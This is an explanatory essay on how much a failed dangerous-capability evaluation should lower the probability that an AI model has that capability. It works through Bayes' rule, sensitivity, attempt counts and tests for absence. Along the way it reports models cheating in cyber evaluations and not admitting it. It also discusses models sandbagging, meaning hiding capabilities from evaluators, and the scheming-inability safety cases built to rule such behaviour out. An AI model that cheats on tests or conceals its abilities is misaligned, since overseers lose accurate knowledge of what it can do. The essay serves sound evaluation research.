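# How Much a Failed Attempt to Elicit a Dangerous AI Capability Should Lower the Probability That the Model Has It

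## What a failed attempt is evidence of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers rely on the results when they decide how to train a model and whether to release it. Often the model does not show the capability, which is called a null result. A null result is usually some evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the strength of that evidence varies a great deal between evaluations, because it depends on how likely the model would have been to fail if it had the capability.

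The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a case of this kind in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's new model, directed by testers to attack simulated networks, was the first to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

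A reader who thought before the report that the model had a 50% chance of being able to attack industrial equipment should barely lower that estimate because of the failure. The model got stuck on the IT sections of the simulation, and AISI wrote that the result does not necessarily show weakness at attacks on industrial systems. A model with great skill at industrial controls would leave the same record as a model with none if both stalled on the IT sections. The failure is much better evidence about whether the model could carry out the whole attack unaided.

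### Which capability, and in whose hands

"The model can attack industrial systems" is too loose a statement to have a probability, partly because a model's performance varies with how it is used. Elicitation means any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and agent scaffolds, which guide the model through repeated rounds of decision and revision. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who asks once and records a failure has tested a much weaker system than a determined user could assemble.

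*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for this gap. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator when a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it. The researchers deliberately created such cases by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

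An evaluation shows only what a model does, and whether the model has a capability must be inferred from that. Good performance under one reasonable prompt establishes that it does, but no finite number of failures can rule out an untried prompt that would work. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. We can still estimate a probability without proof, but the hypothesis that some prompt would elicit the capability is awkward to assign one to, because it sets no limit on how long anyone may search. The hypothesis is also too narrow because, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out capabilities that a user could easily bring out by fine-tuning (training the model a little further).

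A usable capability claim is a hypothesis that a stated person or group, with stated effort and tools, could get the model to do the task at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* comes close to this form. In AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a token budget limits how many it may use before the run stops.) The budget is an essential part of the claim, because a claim that is false at 2.5 million tokens may be true of the same model at 100 million. AISI set the budget low to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that it understates what frontier models can do. Without the cap, the newest models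 succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the figure.

The exact version of the model also needs to be specified. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint may really have been incapable, so this does not show that the April evaluation missed anything. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes an "early" version from a much stronger "April" version, and Anthropic released the stronger one to the partner companies in its security programme. If AISI's first report concerned the early version, as its mention of a newer checkpoint suggests, then anyone who applied the null result to the model the partners received was using a result from a different version.

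The actor in a capability claim can be a person or the model itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment, where new inputs could trigger dangerous behaviour. Both use much the same techniques, but a failed attempt has different evidential weight in each case.

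When the concern is human misuse, testers stand in for the misusers, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. The post imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team is probably larger and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists it represents, so if it fails, they would probably fail too. It does not outclass the whole open-source community, so its failure is weaker evidence about what that community could do with a model anyone can download. Extra testers help less when the concern is the model's own conduct, because the model might be sandbagging (concealing its true capability during an evaluation), and it would do so however many testers there were. The post compares this to a prisoner whose warden invites him to attempt an escape so that the warden can see how clever he is.

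In either case the evaluator usually tests a proxy task, a safer or easier task in place of the dangerous one, and then extrapolates. A failure is more informative about real attacks if the proxy was easier than they would be. AISI notes that its April simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that fails under those conditions would probably fail against a defended site too. A tight token budget or a crude scaffold makes a failure less informative, because a real attacker might not face those limits.

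### Bayes' rule for a null result

Medicine has a settled way to interpret tests that can miss a disease. Each test has a sensitivity, the probability of a positive result if the patient has the disease, and a false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result if the patient does not. To interpret a negative result, a doctor needs both numbers and an estimate of how probable the disease was before the test, because a negative result is less reassuring when the patient has every symptom.

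The same quantities apply to an AI evaluation. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that the whole evaluation, including all attempts and elicitation, shows the capability if the model has it. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that the evaluation reports the capability if the model lacks it. The prior, p, is the probability before the result is known that the capability claim is true, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The claim is either true or false, so the prior and posterior describe how uncertain someone with given information should be about it.

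The analogy with medical testing is limited because s is harder to measure for elicitation. Medical researchers can estimate a test's sensitivity by trying it on many patients whose disease they have confirmed by other means, and patients can't hide an infection from a blood test. Evaluators seldom have many models they know to be dangerous, and a model may hide a capability, so they often have to rely on judgement to estimate s.

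Let C stand for "the capability claim is true" and N for "the evaluation gave a null result". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after the failure:

P(C | N) = P(N | C) × P(C) / P(N)

P(not C | N) = P(N | not C) × P(not C) / P(N)

The vertical bar means "given". A capable model produces a null result with probability 1 − s, and an incapable one with probability 1 − f. Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(N) and leaves the rule in odds form:

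posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio (LR) of the null result, and the failure affects the odds only through this ratio.

Suppose the reader with the 50% prior judges that an evaluation had a sensitivity of 50% and no false positives. The likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0) = 0.5, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become posterior odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one third. Counting gives the same answer. If 500 of 1,000 models are capable, the evaluation detects the capability in 250 of them and misses it in the other 250. It also detects nothing in the 500 incapable models, so 250 of the 750 failed attempts, or one third, are on capable models.

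False positives also weaken a null result, though less obviously. If f were 20% in the same example, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the posterior 38%, because an incapable model would no longer always fail. An incapable model can pass by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

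Under this rule, absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever s exceeds f, because the likelihood ratio is then below 1. When s equals f, the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence either way. The Cooling Tower case is close to this on the narrow question of whether the model has skill with industrial controls. If the model was equally likely to stall on the IT sections with or without that skill, a reader who began at 50% should stay at 50%.

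Evaluators often avoid all this by describing their results as lower limits. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that its later cyber findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That advice is sensible for a success, but it yields almost nothing for a failure, because a floor of zero is compatible with any level of ability. Learning more from a failure requires at least a rough estimate of s.

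### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

The probability that a capable model would fail, P(N | C), depends on the test and the claim being tested. The probability that a model is capable given that it failed, P(C | N), also depends on the prior. In the worked example, P(N | C) is 50% and P(C | N) is 33%.

If an evaluation catches 90% of capable models, the probability that a capable model fails it, P(N | C), is 10%. It is easy to mistake this for the probability that a model that failed is capable, which also depends on the prior. With a prior of 50% and no false positives, the correct posterior is 9%, so the mistake does almost no harm, which may be why it is easy to keep making. With a prior of 90%, multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 0.1 gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or a posterior of 47%. Someone who had good reason to expect the capability and used the 10%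 figure would understate the remaining probability almost fivefold.

Another version of the mistake is to apply the sensitivity measured for one claim to a different claim. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a simulated company network with stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to solve it. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run (11 of 11 and 12 of 12, respectively, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Those successes show that Sol didn't fail because the task was impossible. But it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the test has a sensitivity near 100% and that Sol is almost certainly incapable.

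But 23 successes in 23 completed runs measure how often the simulation detects models as strong as the two Astras working alone, not how often it would detect a model that could breach such a network with an expert's help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

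A configuration error also started the models deeper inside the network than AISI had intended. If the claim is about an attacker who starts outside the network, the Astra successes could be false positives. Sol's failures would be stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, assuming it had the same head start.

A reader might start with a 50% probability that Sol can breach this network alone and a 50% probability that a skilled attacker could do it with Sol's help, then put the sensitivity at 90% for the first claim and 20% for the second. Both sensitivities are guesses, used only to show the arithmetic. With no false positives, the same failed runs lower the probability of unaided success to 9% and the probability of success with a skilled attacker to 44%.

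## How low sensitivity shrinks the update

If incapable models never pass, f is zero and the likelihood ratio of a null result is simply 1 − s. Converting the posterior odds back into a probability then gives:

posterior = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Three priors and three sensitivities give these posteriors:

| Prior | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
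| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |

If an evaluation detects a capability in only one in five of the models that have it, a failed attempt should hardly change anyone's estimate. Even at 90% sensitivity, a failed attempt lowers an 80% prior only to 29%, which is almost three times the starting estimate of someone with a 10% prior.

The posterior odds depend on the miss rate, 1 − s, so a given gain in sensitivity lowers them by a larger factor when sensitivity is already high. Raising sensitivity from zero to 50% halves the odds. Raising it from 90% to 95% also halves them, and raising it from 95% to 99% divides them by five. Most of the reassurance an evaluation can give therefore comes from eliminating the last few ways it could miss a capable model.

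Sensitivity can be low even after many failed attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a system that does harm once in 1,000 trials with one that does harm once in 2,000. If testers run 520 trials and see no harm, the likelihood ratio is only 0.77. That would lower a 50% prior that the system is the more harmful one to 44%, the same drop that a negative result from a test with 20% sensitivity would produce.

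### The sensitivity that a conclusion requires

Evaluators can also start from the posterior they want to reach and work out how good the evaluation has to be. With no false positives, the rule is:

1 − s ≤ target odds / prior odds

Going from 50% to 1% means going from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1 to 99. The evaluation may miss at most one capable model in 99, so it needs a sensitivity of about 99%. Other starting points and targets give these minimum sensitivities:

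| Prior | To reach 10% | To reach 5% | To reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.6% | 78.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

It is hard to show that an evaluation is this sensitive. An evaluator who tested the procedure on positive controls, models known to have the capability, would need roughly 300 detections in a row to be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 99%. This is because a procedure with a sensitivity of exactly 99% would detect the capability in all 300 models about 5% of the time. Evaluators are unlikely to have nearly that many suitable models. A claim that one failed evaluation has lowered the probability from 50% to 1% therefore rests mostly on judgement about the procedure.

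### Absence of evidence

However weak the evaluation, a null result lowers any prior between 0% and 100% exactly when s exceeds f, because only then is the likelihood ratio below 1. Another way to see this is that the prior must equal the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(C) = P(success) × P(C | success) + P(N) × P(C | N)

The probabilities after a success and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the prior. So if a success would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, but it can't lower it far if failure was very likely anyway. With a prior of 50%, a sensitivity of 20% and no false positives, there is a 10% chance of a success, which would raise the probability by 50 percentage points, and a 90% chance of a failure, which would lower it by about 5.6 points. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the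 fall are both 5 points, so they cancel out.

This seems to contradict the well-known slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland (1995) used the slogan as the title of a paper warning doctors against calling a clinical trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between treatments. In one of their examples, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins and concluded that they were equally effective. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed.

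The Bayesian formula supports the complaint. By convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference. Since s and f are both about 5%, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the lack of a significant difference was almost no evidence about whether a worthwhile difference existed.

Weak trials can mislead even when there are many of them. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, only five of which found a significant effect. Other researchers pooled the trials and found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. If we take 5 in 24 as a rough sensitivity and 5% as the false-positive rate, a single non-significant trial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83 and should lower a 50% prior only to 45%. Concluding that the drugs didn't work because 19 of the 24 trials were non-significant would have been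 a serious mistake, since useless drugs would have produced only about one significant result, not five.

The opposite slogan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). His example is Earl Warren, who argued at a 1942 congressional hearing that Japanese Americans should be treated as a threat. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But sabotage would surely have been evidence of an organised conspiracy, so its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one.

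A more defensible inference resembles Warren's. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be incapable, capable and cooperative, or capable and sandbagging. The evaluation always detects the capability in a cooperative model that has it and never detects it in a sandbagging one. After a null result, the probability of sandbagging rises from 33% to 50%, while the probability that the model is capable falls from 67% to 50%. The evaluator can reasonably become more worried about concealment while becoming less confident that the capability exists.

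Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains when absence of evidence is evidence of absence and when it is not. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there always covers up any tracks, the snow will be clear whether or not a bear came, so clear snow is no longer evidence. Seeing no tracks is also no evidence for someone who never looks outside. A model that always conceals a capability is like the friend, and an evaluator who never runs a relevant test is like the person who never looks outside.

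Stephens suggests that the slogan is popular partly because people are thinking of deduction, where failing to prove something true does not prove it false. That point is correct, and so is Altman and Bland's point about weak studies, but it is a mistake to conclude that a failed search has no weight. Stephens acknowledges that his argument establishes only the direction of the update, not its size.

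In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer offers a recent dissent from geology. He argues that scientists who study the distant past often rely on missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any, and that they are justified because the gap lets them investigate auxiliary hypotheses. This is compatible with a small Bayesian update. A weak AI evaluation can be useful in the same way, because a failure may hardly change the probability of the capability but still prompt someone to check whether the elicitation worked.

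### False positives and cheating

Radar engineers use the same likelihood ratio for a negative reading. An operator who lowers the signal strength required for a detection can raise both s and f. In one example from Cassady's (2019) *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a strict threshold detects 50% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 8%, and a looser one detects 80% with a false-alarm rate of 35%. A negative reading multiplies the odds that a target is present by 0.54 under the strict threshold and by 0.31 under the loose one. Negatives are more informative under the loose threshold because the gain in sensitivity outweighs the increase in false alarms.

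AI evaluators make a similar choice when they decide whether partial progress, or success with hints, counts as showing the capability. A lenient standard makes a failure more reassuring and a success less convincing. An evaluator who mainly wants to rule out danger may reasonably prefer a lenient standard.

Cheating produces false positives without any such benefit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as using a shortcut or workaround outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in cyber evaluations attempted it at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer.

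Undetected cheating is hard to rule out because models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no model has cheated successfully in its published capability results, so f is probably low there, but this depends on reviewers noticing any cheating.

A small false-positive rate barely weakens the evidence from a failed attempt. If the prior and the sensitivity are both 50%, raising the false-positive rate f from zero to 5% moves the posterior after a failure from 33% to 34%. If f were 40%, the posterior would be 45%, and the failure would provide almost no evidence. False positives weaken the evidence from a success much more. With the same prior and sensitivity, an f of 5% lowers the posterior after a success from 100% to 91%.

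How evaluators treat detected cheating can matter more. Suppose that any model, capable or not, cheats in 40% of runs, and that a capable model succeeds in half of the runs where it doesn't cheat. If evaluators discard the runs with cheating and repeat them, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 50% prior to 33%. If they record those runs as failures, a capable model fails 70% of the time, and a failure lowers the prior only to 41%. A disqualified run contains no honest attempt, so counting it as a failure weakens the evidence. The example assumes that capable and incapable models cheat equally often. AISI's data give this some support, because more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often.

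### When the sensitivity is unknown

Evaluators rarely know s, but they can still calculate a posterior if they can assign probabilities to its possible values. If the quality of the test does not depend on whether the model is capable, the probability that a capable model fails is one minus the mean of s. For example, if s is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, its mean is 50%, and a failure lowers an 80% prior to 67%.

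Using the mean limits the update whenever the evaluation might have been useless. If there is a 10% chance that it was, for example because a tool was broken, its mean sensitivity cannot exceed 90%. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below 0.1, and a 50% prior cannot fall below 9%, however good the evaluation would have been with a working tool. To get from 50% to 1%, an evaluator has to be about 99% sure that the test worked at all.

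A surprising failure also counts against the test. Consider 1,000 evaluations, half with a sensitivity of 90% ("strong") and half with a sensitivity of 10% ("weak"), and no false positives. The number of null results from each source depends on the prior:

| Source of the null result | Prior 80% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model, strong test | 40 | 10 |
| Capable model, weak test | 360 | 90 |
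| Incapable model, strong test | 100 | 400 |
| Incapable model, weak test | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 900 |

With the 80% prior, 460 of the 600 null results come from weak tests, so a failure raises the probability that the test was weak from 50% to 77%. Someone who strongly expected the model to succeed therefore has good reason to suspect the test when the model fails. With the 20% prior, the probability rises only to 54% (490 of 900), so someone who expected failure learns very little about the test.

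For this reason, repeating an evaluation of doubtful quality is less useful than it seems. Starting from a prior of 80%, treating two failures on the same test as independent, each with a sensitivity of 50%, gives a posterior of 50%. The correct figure is 62%, because if a capable model has failed once, there is a 90% chance that the test is weak, and the model will probably fail it again. Trying the test on a positive control would be better. If the test detects the capability there, the probability that the test is strong rises to 90% and its mean sensitivity rises to 82%. A single failure by the new model then lowers the 80% prior to 42%, assuming that the capability is no harder to elicit in the new model than in the control.

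The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when a test fails without anyone noticing. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders without hearing them. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to estimate where the wreckage lay. As they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), they applied the null-result formula to each possible location, multiplying the prior probability by the probability that the searchers would have missed wreckage there, and then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

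The calculation depended on whether the beacons had been working. If they had, the listening ships would very likely have detected them, as Stone acknowledges in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), and the wreck would probably not be in the waters the ships had covered. The team gave the investigators one map assuming the beacons had worked and another assuming they had failed. The beacons had in fact failed, and in April 2011, after a week of renewed searching, a search team found the wreckage in an area that the ships appear to have covered. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out that area.

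Stone and colleagues note that search planners often have to estimate subjectively how well their sensors work, because nobody has tested the sensors on the object they are looking for. AI evaluators are in much the same position, and if they use a single estimate of s, they can overlook the possibility that one component failed completely. An evaluator who thinks a tool might have broken should calculate the posterior once assuming it worked and once assuming it broke, as the search team did, and then find out which is true.

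### The objection that evaluations cannot set upper bounds

Some researchers doubt that a failed evaluation can ever provide much reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. After a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited the model's best performance, and the model might succeed with further training or a better scaffold.

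Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, where the model at first exploited only 5% of one class of software vulnerability. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. If the claim had been that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit most of these vulnerabilities with good scaffolding, the original test would have given a null result for a capable model. The case shows that a particular set-up can have very low sensitivity, but it doesn't show how often evaluations miss a capability, because they chose it as a clear illustration.

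They are right that no number of failures proves a model incapable. But they also conclude that a failure does not, on its own, provide strong evidence, and whether that is so depends on s. An evaluator does not need to show that elicitation was optimal. If there is good reason to believe that the sensitivity is at least some value s₀, and there are no false positives, then:

posterior ≤ p(1 − s₀) / (1 − ps₀)

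With a prior of 50% and a sensitivity of at least 80%, the posterior after a failed attempt is at most 17%. This bounds the probability that the capability claim is true, not what the model could ever do. It may be enough for a decision about a specified actor with specified resources.

s₀ is hard to justify. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any inference that a model is safe because an evaluation found no dangerous capability: that evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the proxy tasks could not do the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, all three are true only 73% of the time. If the evaluation cannot detect dangerous capability when any of them is false, its mean sensitivity is at most 73%, and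 a failed elicitation attempt cannot lower a 50% prior below 21%.

The assumption about proxy tasks can fail even when the tests are sound. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and cited evaluations as evidence that the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the need for such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything. If a model could do comparable damage through a single change that its overseers accepted, its failure on stealth tests would be poor evidence about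 harm, even if the tests measured stealth well.

Evaluators can do more to support the assumption about elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that independent reviewers examine the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs. It also treats supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour, as evidence that elicitation was adequate, but warns that fine-tuning could still leave a capability hidden. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the reliability of fine-tuning as a separate premise in the standard argument that a model is incapable. Developers who rely on that premise need evidence that fine-tuning would have revealed the capability in a model that had it.

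Barnett and Thiergart concede that the assumptions may be justifiable for human misuse, because evaluators can have advantages that misusers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training. Much of that advantage disappears if misusers obtain the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), because they could then fine-tune the model themselves.

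An upper bound is hardest to justify when the concern is the model acting on its own. The model might be sandbagging, or it might use abilities that no human evaluator had found. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that developers cannot fine-tune a model on examples of a skill that no human has. If nobody can justify a lower bound on s above zero, s₀ is zero and the formula returns the prior. An evaluator can still have a best estimate of s above zero and update on it, but has no guarantee that the true sensitivity is close to it.

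Numbers for s may also look more precise than they are. Two members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case asked, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true. They found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful. A range can show the uncertainty better than a single figure. With a prior of 50%, a reader who thinks s is between 30% and 70% should report a posterior between 23% and 41%. If the right decision is the same at both ends, there is no need to settle the disagreement about s.

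## How the number of attempts determines sensitivity

Letting a model try a hundred times gives it more chances to reveal a capability than letting it try once. How much this raises sensitivity depends on the per-attempt success rate, q, which is the probability that a capable model succeeds on one attempt under the test's conditions. A capable model fails a single attempt with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances in the others, these probabilities multiply, and the model fails all n attempts with probability (1 − q)^n. The evaluation detects the capability if at least one attempt succeeds, so:

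s = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a capable model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the evaluator makes ten. The model has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing every time, so the sensitivity is only about 40%. With no false positives, ten failures lower a 50% prior to 37%.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of attempts an evaluator needs:

| Per-attempt success rate | For 50% sensitivity | For 90% sensitivity | For 99% sensitivity |
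|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When q is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts needed for the same sensitivity. Twenty-one attempts are almost certain to detect a model that succeeds one time in five, but they have only a 19% chance of detecting one that succeeds one time in a hundred.

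If a model behaved identically on every attempt, q would be either 0 or 1, and one attempt would show which. Real models' behavior varies between attempts, so Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends running each evaluation several times.

Evaluators seldom know q in advance, and a handful of successes gives only a rough estimate of it. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower. If its true success rate is 30%, ten attempts would detect a model like it 97% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and at 7%, ten attempts would miss the model about half the time.

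### The rule of three

An evaluator with no estimate of q can instead ask which values of q would make an unbroken run of failures surprising. The usual standard for surprise is a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They were concerned that a surgeon who had performed an operation 50 times without a death might call it safe, when a death rate of up to 6% would fit that record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. After ten failures, it gives an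 upper limit of 26%, while 3/n gives 30%.

That limit means that a model with a q of 26% or more would fail all ten attempts at most 5% of the time. This is a statement about P(N | C), so it does not show that there is a 95% chance that q is below 26%. Calculating the probability that the model is capable also requires a prior.

Two readers agree that a model either succeeds on 30% of attempts or cannot do the task at all. After ten failures, a reader who initially gave the model a 50% chance of having the capability should lower that to 3%. A reader who began at 95%, perhaps because a slightly weaker model had already done the task, should lower it to 35%. The second reader would be badly wrong to treat the capability as excluded, even though the upper limit of 26%, which is the same for both readers, seems to rule out a 30% success rate.

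Some statisticians try to avoid choosing a prior by using one meant to express ignorance. If every value of q from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, ten failures imply a 95% chance that q is below 24%. That is close to the confidence limit, which helps explain why people confuse the two. But a flat prior makes two assumptions about a hard cyberattack, and few people believe either of them. It treats the model as being as likely to succeed more than 90% of the time as less than 10% of the time, and it gives no weight to the possibility that q is exactly zero.

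Statisticians also disagree about which prior expresses ignorance. After ten failures, the flat prior gives an 8.3% chance of success on the eleventh attempt, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to state an informative prior openly, and warns that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire when the numbers go into later calculations.

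The upper limit is a useful summary of how much testing took place but a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk, so it can mislead when used to compare models. Suppose model A failed all 10 of its attempts and model B succeeded in 10 of 100. Someone who uses the upper limit for A and the observed rate for B will put A at 26% and B at 10%, and so rank A as more dangerous even though it has never done the task. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing the two measures this way, and adds that pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits.

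### Tests designed to show absence

An evaluator can set a limit on the success rate first and plan enough attempts to test it, rather than deriving the limit from the data with the rule of three. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim of absence as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials, and uses the number of successes to decide whether to conclude that the true success rate is below p₀. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests that hold even when n is small.

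With a threshold of 10% and a 5% limit on false reassurance, the simplest exact test requires 29 attempts without a success, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Ten failures are too few, since a model at the threshold would produce them 35% of the time. The 29-attempt test would also fail to clear a model with a true success rate of 1%, safely below the threshold, about a quarter of the time, because the model would succeed at least once. Allowing one success in 46 attempts keeps false reassurance below 5% and clears the 1% model 92% of the time.

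Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The general method is to update a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop when it leaves a preset range. Suppose the evaluator must decide whether the success rate is 10% or 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator declares the dangerous rate absent when the ratio drops below 1/19 and present when it rises above 19. Thirty-one failures in a row are enough to stop. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, their procedure uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, a large saving if each attempt uses millions of tokens.

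Applying these tools to published evaluation data showed that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

When evaluators check many capabilities, each additional test is another chance of false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this with standard methods. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of attempts needed for each rises from 29 to 51.

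*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, because strict ones can hide real risks. This is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice to be strict, because they presume that the model has the capability until the trials show otherwise, and a stricter standard then makes it harder to declare a model safe. Most uplift studies start from the assumption that the AI gives no help, so a stricter standard makes it harder to detect danger. For such studies, the paper recommends samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. With a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and would lower a 50% prior to 5%.

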